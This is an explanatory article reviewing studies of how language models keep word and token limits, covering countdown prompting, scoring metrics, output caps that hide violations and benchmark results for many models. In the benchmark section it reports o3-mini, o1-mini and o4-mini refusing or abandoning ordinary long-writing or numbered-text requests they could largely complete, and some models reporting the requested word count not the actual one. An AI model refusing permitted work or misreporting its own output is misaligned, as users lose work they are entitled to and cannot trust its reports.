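Software then removes the markers and leaves "Tides follow the Moon's steady pull." At each step, the model only has to subtract one from the previous marker. Xie and Lee numbered every word because models count badly over even a few words. If the markers came every ten words, the model would have to count the nine in between.

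When asked to write any coherent passage of a specified length from 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 1.9% of the time with a plain instruction and 94.2% with the countdown. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 0.7% to 86.8%.

The paper's best-known figure comes from its abstract, which reports that GPT-4.1's strict compliance rose from below 30% to above 95% on MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied instructions with length targets. However, the detailed results for that test show a rise from 9.7% to 74.9%. The paper does report a rise from 30.4% to 96.0% for short summaries of news articles, but a condensed table for the same summaries gives a starting point of 72.3%. The countdown clearly helps GPT-4.1 a great deal on every test, but 75% is a better figure than 95% for the compliance it achieves on varied instructions.

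The countdown lowered answer quality on some models. An AI judge rated GPT-4.1's answers on MT-Bench-LI at 4.84 out of 10 with the plain instruction and 4.06 with the countdown. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by a similar amount, GPT-4o's barely changed, and the three Qwen models scored slightly higher with the countdown. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft first and then a counted version in the same reply, its score rose to 5.33, above the plain instruction, but exact compliance fell to 66.9%.

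Xie and Lee didn't measure how many tokens the markers add, but a rough estimate is possible. If a marker such as `<137>` takes about three tokens and an English word about 1.33, a 200-word answer grows from about 270 tokens to 870, more than three times as many. The draft-first version also adds the tokens in the draft. The user has to raise the cap as well, because one sized for the clean text would cut off the counted text less than a third of the way through.

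A generous cap is still necessary because the countdown can fail badly. On MT-Bench-LI, the countdown raised Qwen3-8B's rate of exact compliance from 2.3% to 40.6%, but the average miss also grew from 23 words to 464, which means that some outputs ran far too long. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused to continue or stopped after the first few markers, perhaps because the numbered text resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning. Long texts are also a problem. With exact targets from 16 to 8,192 words or characters, GPT-4.1 complied exactly only 39.1% of the time, though this was far better than the 4.5% it reached with a plain instruction.

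People who run their own models can use the outside counter from *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, which inserts a count at the end of each sentence. This adds far fewer tokens than a marker before every word. For summaries of government reports, it raised the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs within ten words of the target from 6% to 48%, while the quality score went from 4.95 to 4.93. For biographies, the share rose from 9% to 74%. The method doesn't aim for the exact number, and on general questions the models sometimes kept writing until they reached the target, even if the extra text wasn't useful.

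### A length limit among many other rules

Most of these experiments give the model one length limit and few other rules. A real system prompt may contain dozens of rules about tone, format and forbidden words. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules at once. Every prompt included five rules: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence, and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Software checked every rule, and a response counted as perfect only if it broke none.

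| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Perfect responses fall almost to zero by 80 rules, though Eliav's summary puts it at zero. Each percentage is based on 160 essays, so at 80 rules Gemini Flash produced three perfect essays and Qwen 27B produced one.

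A joint score like this makes a model look worse at following any particular rule than it is. If a model followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. Claude Sonnet 5's 93.8% at ten rules works out at over 99% per rule, and at that rate about 60% of its essays would have satisfied all 80 rules. None did, so the added rules must have made the essay harder to get right beyond the effect of multiplying the per-rule rates.

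Eliav doesn't report separately how often the models kept the word-count rule. According to a footnote, the collapse by 80 rules also appears when only the five permanent rules count, so nearly every essay at that point must have broken at least one of those five. It may well have been the word-count range, since dozens of required words have to fit into a short essay, but it could equally have been the closing sentence or the number of paragraphs.

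Rearranging the prompt is unlikely to make a model obey a length limit given alongside many other rules. Eliav presented the rules as plain text, as prose, as a table and in markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists), and no format was reliably best. At 160 rules, moving them all from the system prompt to the user's message changed the share of rules kept by up to 8.7 percentage points, but it helped two models, hurt two others and made no clear difference to the fifth. Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules over several turns or adding a separate checking step. Length suits the checking step because software can count words without the model's help.

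## Measuring whether the limit was kept

Software can count the words in an output, but a tester has to decide whether one word over the limit is a failure and whether an output can also fail by being too short. The common measures differ on these points, so the same outputs can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Violation rate, length deviation and Length Score

The violation rate is the share of outputs that are longer than the stated limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, uses it to test prompts that ask for a given number of words "or less". The violation rate is easy to interpret, but it counts a 101-word output and a 500-word output as equal failures to keep a 100-word limit.

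Length deviation (LD) measures how far an output missed:

LD = (actual length − requested length) / requested length

For a 100-word request, a 130-word output deviates by +30% and a 70-word output by −30%. Dividing the difference by the requested length makes deviations comparable across targets. A miss of 100 words is 625% of a 16-word target but about 1% of an 8,192-word target.

Averaging these deviations can be misleading because long and short outputs cancel out. The mean absolute deviation avoids this by ignoring the signs. For exact targets, LIFEBENCH (Zhang and colleagues) reports this absolute version in its "LD" column. The 31% listed for GPT-4o therefore means that its outputs were, on average, 31% too long or too short.

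A few very long outputs can still dominate the mean absolute deviation, since an output can be at most 100% too short but has no such bound on the long side. A 2,000-word answer to a request for 16 words has a deviation of 12,400%. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert each deviation into a Length Score between 0 and 100. For an exact target, the formula depends on which way the output missed:

- too short: 100 × exp(5 × LD)
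- too long: 100 × exp(−2 × LD)

LD is a fraction here, so an output that is 20% too short has an LD of −0.2. An output of exactly the requested length scores 100. For a maximum, every output within the limit scores 100, and longer ones follow the second formula. For a minimum, every output that reaches it scores 100, and shorter ones follow the first formula.

Because the Length Score can't fall below zero, one enormous output can lower the average only by a limited amount. Suri-I-ORPO, a model trained to write long texts, overshot by an average of 1,838% in one test that set a maximum length, yet its Length Score was 53.6. Some of its outputs must have been far over the limit, while many others kept within it or came close.

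### Five outputs under a 100-word limit

Suppose a model receives a 100-word limit five times and writes 80, 95, 104, 160 and 61 words.

| Words written | Length deviation | Over 100 words? | Length Score, "exactly 100" | Length Score, "at most 100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20% | No | 36.8 | 100 |
| 95 | −5% | No | 77.9 | 100 |
| 104 | +4% | Yes | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| 160 | +60% | Yes | 30.1 | 30.1 |
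| 61 | −39% | No | 14.2 | 100 |
| **Average: 100** | **0%** | **40% violations** | **50.3** | **84.5** |

Two of the five outputs break the limit, and the mean absolute deviation is 25.6%. Reporting only the average length (exactly 100 words) and the average deviation (zero) would make obedience look perfect.

Other scoring formulas would give different results. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, gives each output a reward of 1 minus its absolute deviation, or zero if the deviation is above 100%. The same five outputs average 0.74 on that scale, so a score of 74% in one paper and 50 in another could describe identical outputs.

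### Which error matters more

The Length Score penalises outputs that are too short more heavily than those that are too long because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a user can delete surplus text but would have to supply missing text. Their formula gives 8.2 to an output that is 50% too short and 36.8 to one that is 50% too long. Their appendix gives 22.3 for the long output, which would require a coefficient of 3 instead of 2. The 22.3 is probably a slip, since the formula has a 2 everywhere they print it and *Length Value Model* also uses 2.

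Their argument makes sense for someone who has asked for a 2,000-word article. Someone enforcing a maximum would want the reverse, because a short output still fits the space. In the example, the 61-word output is within the 100-word limit but scores 14.2, while the 160-word output exceeds it and scores 30.1. Swapping the two coefficients would change the scores to 45.8 and 5.0, respectively.

The "at most" version of the score removes the penalty for short outputs but still penalizes small overshoots only slightly. The 104-word output scores 92.3, although a form with a 100-word limit would reject it. For a strict maximum, the violation rate is the better main measure, with the size of the overshoots reported alongside it.

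### Limits that are too easy to keep

Under a 1,000-word limit, a model that always writes 50 words has a violation rate of 0% and an "at most" Length Score of 100. GPT-4o came close to this on LIFEBENCH, where it missed exact targets of 8,192 words by 86% on average but scored 100 when 8,192 words was the maximum.

A violation rate is therefore informative only alongside the model's natural length on the same prompts. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with no limit and with limits from 50 to 1,000 words. These are the average word counts for three of the models:

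| Model | No limit | Limit of 50 | Limit of 200 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 190 | 732 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 185 | 504 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 107 | 280 |

Kimi K3 had to cut its usual answer by more than half to keep a 200-word limit, whereas Grok 4's usual answer already fit. The 50-word limit tests all three models, since even Grok 4 had to cut its usual length by 72%.

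With no limit, all eight models typically gave answers that were already within 1,000 words. When the prompt stated a 1,000-word limit, they all wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much, perhaps because the number suggested that the user expected a long answer. A loose limit can thus change a model's output without testing whether the model can stay within it.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measure compliance by dividing the average length by the limit. Grok averaged 280 words under a 1,000-word limit, so it got the lowest compliance score in the study, 0.28, even though 280 words fully complies with a maximum of 1,000. The ratio would be a fair measure if the models had to write 1,000 words.

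Average lengths also don't show how often a model broke the limit. Given the 50-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 49 words. If its answers had been spread evenly from 44 to 54 words, 36% would have been too long.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* has a good method for choosing limits short enough to constrain a model's answers. For each of 802 prompts, it collects unrestricted answers from three strong models and uses the length of the shortest as the limit. This limit is demanding for most models, and the shortest answer shows that it can be met. A tester with only one model could instead set the limit for each prompt at, say, half the length of that model's unrestricted answer.

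A model can keep to even a tight limit and still write useless answers. On the MT-Bench-LI test, a version of Llama 3 8B without instruction training broke the limit 27.9% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. But Llama's answers won only 2.3% of comparisons against a fixed set of good answers, while GPT-4 Turbo's won 27.5%. An AI judge decided these comparisons, except that any answer over the limit lost automatically. The win rate is useful alongside the violation rate because a model can't raise it by writing short nonsense.

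### A cap can hide disobedience

A tester who enforces the limit while measuring obedience will overestimate how well the model obeys. Suppose the software had stopped the five example outputs at 120 words, or at 100. Real caps are set in tokens, but using words keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Cap | Recorded lengths | Violation rate | Mean absolute deviation | Length Score, "exactly 100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
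| None | 80, 95, 104, 160, 61 | 40% | 25.6% | 50.3 |
| 120 words | 80, 95, 104, 120, 61 | 40% | 17.6% | 57.6 |
| 100 words | 80, 95, 100, 100, 61 | 0% | 12.8% | 65.8 |

The model is no better at keeping to the limit from one row to the next. A truncation cap above the stated limit leaves the violation rate correct but makes the overshoots look smaller, while a cap at the limit makes violations impossible.

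Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, report figures that are easy to misread for this reason. They tested eight models on five sets of questions with short answers, such as a number or a letter. In one condition, software stripped words out of the question. In the other, the question stayed whole and the prompt told the model to shorten its answer. At the strictest level, both conditions had a cap of 20 tokens:

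| | Shortened question | Shortened answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit in the printed prompt | None | 15 tokens |
| Cap | 20 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Average output | 19.8 tokens | 9.9 tokens |
| Reported violation rate | 99.0% (over 15 tokens) | 0.0% (over 20 tokens) |

The prompt printed for the first condition contains only an instruction to give an accurate and complete answer, and the 15-token limit applied to the question, although the paper describes the models as "asked to compress to 15 tokens but allowed up to 20". The 99.0% is therefore the share of outputs that exceeded 15 tokens when, judging by that prompt, the models had not been told to stop there, so it does not measure disobedience.

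The first condition shows how much length a cap can conceal. The outputs averaged 19.8 tokens with a maximum of 20, so roughly three quarters of them or more must have hit the cap. The paper's figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions suggest how long such outputs might otherwise have been. Haiku averaged 170 tokens with the full question, the same prompt and a 400-token cap, but 20.0 with the shortened question and the 20-token cap. If the prompt had asked for 15 tokens and Haiku had ignored it, the measured overshoot would have been 33% with the smaller cap and more than 1,000% with the larger one.

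In the second condition, the prompt told the models to use 15 tokens or fewer. But the reported 0.0% counts only outputs longer than 20 tokens, which the cap made impossible, so it would have been the same even if every model had ignored the instruction. The average of 9.9 tokens is better evidence that the instruction had an effect, though it doesn't show how many outputs were over 15.

Adeyemi and colleagues don't report that share, but it was probably not zero. One of the eight models was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and they say its thinking used up the 20 tokens before its answer began. Each model produced an eighth of the outputs, so if thinking counts towards the 15-token limit, about 12% of all outputs probably exceeded it because of this model alone.

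Testers should therefore measure obedience with a cap far above both the stated limit and the length the model would write if given no limit. If an output still reaches that cap, its recorded length is only a minimum for what the model would have written. Testers can add a tight cap when the model goes into use.

An output cap that is too small can make a model seem worse at following exact and minimum lengths than it is. Zhang and colleagues capped output at 65,536 tokens, or at the model's own maximum if that was lower. For nine of their 26 models, the maximum was 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 English words by the usual rule of thumb. Those models would typically have hit the cap before reaching the test's longest English target of 8,192 words.

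### What to count

Tokenizers split text differently, so a tester checking a token limit has to choose one. Adeyemi and colleagues used the tokenizer of the model under test, which is the natural choice because the cap and the bill are counted in the same units.

Word counts also depend on the software. Splitting at the spaces gives seven words for the sentence "The state-of-the-art model's score rose 3.5 points." *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* counts words with NLTK, a standard language-processing tool, and leaves out punctuation. NLTK normally separates the possessive ending from "model's", so this method gives eight.

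The pattern in LIFEBENCH counts every unbroken run of letters, digits and straight apostrophes as a word, which gives eleven words for the sentence. It splits "state-of-the-art" into four words and "3.5" into two, although the accompanying text says the count includes hyphenated words. The sentence therefore exceeds a ten-word limit by this method but not by the other two. For Chinese, the same benchmark counts characters.

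Differences between word counters matter most for models that write close to the limit. If a model averages 49 words under a limit of 50, the way a counter treats a few hyphenated words can change the model's violation rate considerably. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), which tests how well models revise a text after exact feedback, uses one word counter throughout. Testers should do the same and publish the counting rule.

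A model shouldn't be used to count the words in its own output. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to add a word count to their outputs, GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction even when its output was a different length.

A tester also has to decide whether thinking tokens count toward the limit. They usually should if the limit exists to control cost, and usually shouldn't if it exists to fit text into a space. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Adeyemi and colleagues found that a model they call GPT-5.4, but list as the August 2025 version of GPT-5, averaged about 56 visible tokens per answer and about 198 billed tokens. Under a 100-token limit, the average answer would comply by the visible count but be almost twice the limit by the billed count.

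A tester can count the tokens in hidden thinking only if the provider reports that count, or reports a total from which the tester can subtract the visible answer's tokens. Either way, the tester has to trust the provider's number. If the limit on hidden thinking is a number of words, the tester can't check it, because there is no text to count.

Empty answers also need a separate count, because they meet any maximum when only visible words are counted. Adeyemi and colleagues left Kimi K2.6 out of their main results because it returned no visible text on 99 to 100% of questions when the prompt asked for a short answer. Its thinking had used up the whole cap each time.

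## How well models keep word limits in ordinary writing

Models usually stay within a maximum word limit when it is close to or above the length they would write anyway. Many current models, including some of the strongest, exceed the limit when a task calls for far more text than it allows. Models have difficulty hitting an exact word count at any length, though they miss by only a few words on very short answers.

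Two tests from 2024, MT-Bench-LI and AlpacaEval-LI, added a maximum word count to existing sets of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models of the time, often broke the limit on MT-Bench-LI. Both tests concentrate on short texts. LIFEBENCH (Zhang et al., 2025) covers a much wider range of lengths.

### Scores at ten limits, from 16 to 8,192 words

LIFEBENCH starts from 360 writing tasks: 120 questions to answer, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 texts to summarise. Half are in English, with limits in words, and half are in Chinese, with limits in characters. Combining each task with ten lengths and three kinds of limit gives 10,800 requests. The 26 models include GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier. These are the average Length Scores across all 26:

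| Limit | "Exactly" | "At most" | "At least" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 57 | 83 | 100 |
| 32 | 56 | 88 | 99 |
| 64 | 57 | 92 | 100 |
| 128 | 59 | 92 | 99 |
| 256 | 62 | 92 | 99 |
| 512 | 58 | 92 | 97 |
| 1,024 | 51 | 95 | 86 |
| 2,048 | 36 | 97 | 65 |
| 4,096 | 27 | 98 | 47 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 99 | 27 |

A text 10% over a maximum still scores 82, so an average of 92 can include many small violations. The scores apply only to limits in words and characters. *Length Value Model* reran the benchmark in tokens and warns against comparing the two sets of results.

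Nineteen of the 26 models averaged above 90 across the ten limits on "at most", compared with six on "at least" and none on "exactly". Besides o3-mini, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0) reached 60 on "exactly".

The "at most" scores rise with the limit because the models rarely wrote enough to reach the higher limits. In an additional test, 16 of the models were told to write at most 16,384 words. Their average lengths were 63% to 96% below the limit, and they scored 97 to 100. GPT-4o got a perfect score with about 650 words, but this has little to do with following instructions, because it wrote only about 980 words when 16,384 was the exact target and about 1,150 when it was the minimum.

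Leaving out the four easy limits, those from 1,024 words up, lowers the average "at most" score only from 92.9 to 89.9. But writing short also raises "at most" scores at small limits. Qwen2.5-7B scored 100 on "at most 64" and 22 on "exactly 64", where its texts averaged about a third too short. Doubao-1.5-Pro had the best "at most" average, 99.9, but wrote about nine words when asked for exactly 16 in English. The full effect of writing short on the scores can't be calculated, because all 10,800 requests specify a length and so don't show how much the models would write without one.

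High scores on both "at most" and "exactly" limits are better evidence that a model can aim for a length than a high score on only one. For example, o3-mini scored 99 on "at most 16" and 97 on "exactly 16".

Different models also had trouble with different maximum lengths. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53 at 16 words and didn't pass 90 until 512. o1-mini did worse in the middle of the range, scoring 96 at 16 words, 75 at 512 and 100 at 8,192. Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning scored lowest at 1,024 words, with 70. A model that can keep to a 50-word limit may therefore not keep to a 500-word one.

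### Long exact targets, early stopping and refusals

Exact-length scores hold up until about 512 words and then fall quickly. The average lengths of the English texts show that models fail in quite different ways:

| Requested words | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 950 | 890 | 1,540 | 1,080 |
| 2,048 | 1,110 | 1,580 | 2,810 | 2,190 |
| 4,096 | 1,020 | 2,620 | 4,790 | 4,260 |
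| 8,192 | 980 | 4,260 | 6,800 | 1,640 |

GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words whether the prompt asked for 1,000 or 8,000. Its maximum output was 16,384 tokens, so truncation doesn't explain the short texts. DeepSeek-R1's output leveled off similarly. Claude wrote more as the target rose but fell further short each time. Gemini exceeded the target in every row but the last.

o3-mini is the odd one. It came within 7% of the target on average up to 4,096 words and then wrote a fifth of what the prompt asked for. The main reason is that it often refused. Zhang and colleagues searched the outputs for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity". They counted a match under 100 words as an outright refusal, and a longer one as a refusal with a partial attempt. Such outputs were negligible up to 1,024 words and stayed below 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words, they passed 10% on average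 and came close to half for o3-mini and o1-mini. o3-mini mostly refused outright, while o1-mini usually wrote part of the text and offered to continue.

o3-mini was largely able to write the long texts it refused to write. When the prompt asked for *at least* 8,192 words, its texts fell short by only 12% on average. Zhang and colleagues suspect the refusals are a side effect of safety training, though they also found refusals in a base model, which has not had that training. A user whose request for an exact long length is refused has good reason to try asking for a minimum instead.

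Many models stopped early without apology, so a search for refusal phrases misses those cases. At the 8,192-word target, 15 of the 26 models averaged 4,096 words or fewer. Some of them had a maximum output too small for the task, but that doesn't explain the short outputs from GPT-4o or o3-mini.

Zhang and colleagues also asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly its maximum output if that was smaller. Only seven models, all Claude or Qwen models, reached the requested length even in the longest tenth of their outputs.

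Models built for long writing did better on long targets and worse on short ones. At 8,192 words, LongWriter-GLM4-9B scored 34 and the ordinary GLM-4-9B scored 2. At 16 words, LongWriter-GLM4-9B scored 36 and GLM-4-9B scored 53.

### Summaries, long inputs and Chinese

Of the 26 models, 19 had their lowest exact-length score in summarisation, and 14 had their highest in creative writing. The texts to summarise were 10,000 to 15,000 words long, and the models had the most trouble condensing them into very short summaries. At long targets, accuracy fell less for summaries than for the other tasks, but it was still poor.

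To test whether the long input was the cause, Zhang and colleagues took 16 of these texts and cut each to three sizes: under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000. They then asked for a continuation at each of the ten exact lengths. The scores of 21 models fell as the input grew, by up to 13.6 points. In the appendix, they interpret the same experiment more positively, saying that a long input gives a model more material and so helps it reach long targets. Both could be true if the gains at long targets are smaller than the losses elsewhere.

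The paper's main text also reports that nearly all models did worse in Chinese, while its appendix finds neither language consistently better. The measured lengths support the narrower claim that most models write more in Chinese than in English, relative to the target. With an exact target of 128, GPT-4o averaged 2% too short in English and 34% too long in Chinese. With a target of 4,096, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 36% too short in English but only 6% too short in Chinese. Writing more therefore reduces accuracy at short targets and improves it at long ones, which may be why the two summaries disagree. The same target also calls for a shorter text in Chinese, because length is counted in characters and many Chinese words take two.

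For anyone setting a maximum in Chinese, the overshoot at short lengths matters most. Testing the same prompt in English could easily miss it.

### When models count their own words

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could report the length of their own texts. They gave the models a smaller set of 60 tasks, with targets from 128 to 8,192 words, and asked them to put the actual word count at the end of each text.

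Most texts exceeded short targets and fell short of long ones. The word counts the models reported erred in the same directions but were consistently closer to the target than the actual lengths were. The exceptions were o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which consistently reported fewer words than they had written.

The models with the more accurate counts, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the best at writing to exact lengths. Knowing the length may help a model control it, or stronger models may just be better at both.

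In another test, the models had to insert a marker after every 100 words. Most kept the spacing close to 100 words in shorter texts, but some became erratic in longer ones. Qwen2.5-7B's markers were 50 to 800 words apart. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning stayed close to 100 throughout, so at least some models could keep track of length over short stretches.

Asked to rewrite a short story in exactly 16 words, Claude drafted sentences in its reasoning trace, numbered the words and revised until one fitted. The result was correct, but the reasoning took 466 words. When the target was 1,024 words, Claude used 5,910 words of reasoning, arrived at a total of "1024 words exactly" and produced 1,088. It had counted ten words in "It looked like the perfect day for the beach", which has nine. These are single examples, but they show that a model can count words in its reasoning trace and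 still get the total wrong.

### Short limits on newer models

The best recent evidence on short maximums comes from Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, who put their 28 contested questions to eight models in July and August 2026. Each model answered every question five times at each length. The prompt set a maximum ("Write no more than 50 words") or left the length open. These are the average word counts:

| Model | No limit | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 1,000 |
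|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 96 | 142 | 190 | 732 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 94 | 141 | 190 | 881 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 393 | 42 | 88 | 120 | 146 | 612 |
| GLM-5.2 | 382 | 44 | 92 | 133 | 168 | 587 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 373 | 43 | 86 | 126 | 163 | 571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 317 | 41 | 83 | 117 | 143 | 442 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 92 | 140 | 185 | 504 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 63 | 88 | 107 | 280 |

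No model's average length exceeded the limit. At limits from 50 to 200 words, Claude, Kimi and GPT-4o averaged just below the limit, while Gemini, Gemma and Grok fell further below it as it rose. Every model except Grok would normally have written well over 200 words, so these limits shortened the answers.

With a 1,000-word limit, lengths ranged from 280 words for Grok to 881 for Claude. The limit was a maximum well above every model's usual length, so the spread reflects how much of the available space each model filled, not a failure to keep the limit.

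A limit can also shorten an answer that would already have fit. Grok usually wrote 181 words, but it wrote only 107 under a 200-word limit. All eight models wrote more under the 1,000-word limit than with no limit, so stating a generous maximum "just in case" can lengthen an answer that the user wants kept short.

Newer models still have difficulty hitting exact lengths, even when the answer is a single sentence. Zhan and colleagues found that eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, hit exact targets of 5 to 12 words about half the time with a plain instruction. But the average error over all answers was only 0.71 words, or about 1.4 words per miss. In a repeat of the test, 31.5% of answers were too short and 19.3% were too long. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it could not draft and count first, and its result may understate its ability.

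### A 3,000-word limit on a much longer task

All of these maximums were either short or too generous to matter much. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested a long but tight one in *MA-Bench*. They gave 20 models a packet of ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief covering twelve steps. The prompt stated a limit of 3,000 words. Software cut anything longer before grading, but the researchers recorded the full length first, so violations can still be identified.

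| Model | Average words | Longest brief | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 6,940 | 30 of 30 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4,569 | 7,610 | 29 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,341 | 3,967 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 3,798 | 39 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,701 | 8,141 | 23 of 30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3,356 | 4,464 | 23 of 30 |
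| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 4,429 | 23 of 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3,155 | 3,778 | 21 of 30 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 3,563 | 6,995 | 18 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 3,517 | 17 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 3,576 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,435 | 3,898 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,416 | 2,939 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 2,826 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,111 | 2,296 | 0 of 30 |
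| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 2,569 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,663 | 2,089 | 0 of 30 |

Thirteen of the 20 models exceeded the word limit at least once, and 289 of the 660 briefs (44%) were too long. Claude Fable 5.1's average overstates how well it kept to the limit, because a content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs mid-sentence.

This result is very different from the average score of 97 on LIFEBENCH's 2,048-word maximum. Newer models can write much longer texts than most of the models in LIFEBENCH, and this task encourages long texts. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words and GPT-5.4's averaged 5,898. When the prompt stated the limit, both models cut their output by about two thirds and never exceeded it. They are the clearest examples here of models obeying a limit that required large cuts.

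Removing the word limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 0.485 to about 0.563 and GPT-5.4's from 0.370 to about 0.493, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. The extra words contained material that the graders wanted. A model that exceeds the limit may be giving it too little weight relative to completeness, which the prompt also requires.

The newest or most capable model in a family doesn't necessarily keep to word limits best. Claude Sonnet 5 never went over, whereas Claude Opus 5 did in nine briefs out of ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations, but every brief from Gemini 3.8 Flash was too long. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose briefs averaged 4,922 words at low reasoning effort and 5,453 at high.

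The seven models with no violations each averaged between 55% and 81% of the limit. Kimi K3's briefs averaged 2,819 words, which is within the limit, but a third of them exceeded it. With a 50-word limit, its responses averaged 48 words, so some of those may also have been too long.

These results all come from one kind of document at one length limit, and the models may rank differently on a 200-word email. The newest models in *MA-Bench* are Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it doesn't include Gemini 4. For a newer model, it's worth running a small test.

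### Obedience by size of limit

The scores in this table are average Length Scores, and the last column gives some of the newest models in each test.

| Limit | Kind | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12 words | Exact | About 50% of answers complied; misses averaged 1.4 words | Zhan and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| 8 to 12 words | Range | 89% of answers complied | Zhan and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
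| 16 to 512 words | Exact | Scores of 56 to 62 | Zhang and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 |
| 16 to 512 words | Maximum | Scores of 83 to 92 | Zhang and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 |
| 50 to 200 words | Maximum | Average lengths between 54% and 98% of the limit | Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan: Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 |
| 1,000 words | Maximum, above natural length | Average lengths of 280 to 881 words | Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan: Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 |
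| 3,000 words | Maximum, on a task that invites far more | 44% of briefs too long; 7 of 20 models never over | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| 1,024 to 8,192 words | Maximum, rarely tight | Scores of 95 to 99 | Zhang and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 |
| 1,024 to 8,192 words | Exact | Scores falling from 51 to 15 | Zhang and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 |

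## How well reasoning models keep token limits on their thinking

Reasoning models follow token limits on their thinking much less reliably than many of them follow word limits on their answers. They tend to think for about as many tokens as they would without a limit, though modestly fewer when the prompt states a small limit.

Three tests put a token budget for thinking in the prompt and counted how many thinking tokens the model used. All three used open models, so anyone can read the reasoning traces and count their tokens.

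### DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems

In the first test, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US school students. They prompted the model to think for "around" a given number of tokens on each problem, to finish within 100 tokens of that number, and to take the budget "very seriously and keep track of it." They used six budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and also ran the problems with no budget.

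R1 used about 8,000 thinking tokens regardless of the length requested in the prompt. Raising the request from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens made the average response about 20% longer, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only another 5%. R1 therefore used several times the smallest budget and about a quarter of the largest. Both are misses, because the prompt asked for an approximate length, not a maximum. Accuracy did not correlate with the requested length, which is unsurprising because the amount of thinking barely changed.

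Only one trace mentioned the budget. While trying to count the intersections of two curves, R1 wrote that it was aiming to stay within 16,000 tokens and might look for another approach.

The researchers saw the same pattern with two other wordings. One asked for "roughly" N tokens. The other told the model that its thinking budget was N tokens and that it should think in less than that. Under the second wording, 8,000 tokens of thinking complies with a 32,000-token limit, so R1 broke only the smaller limits.

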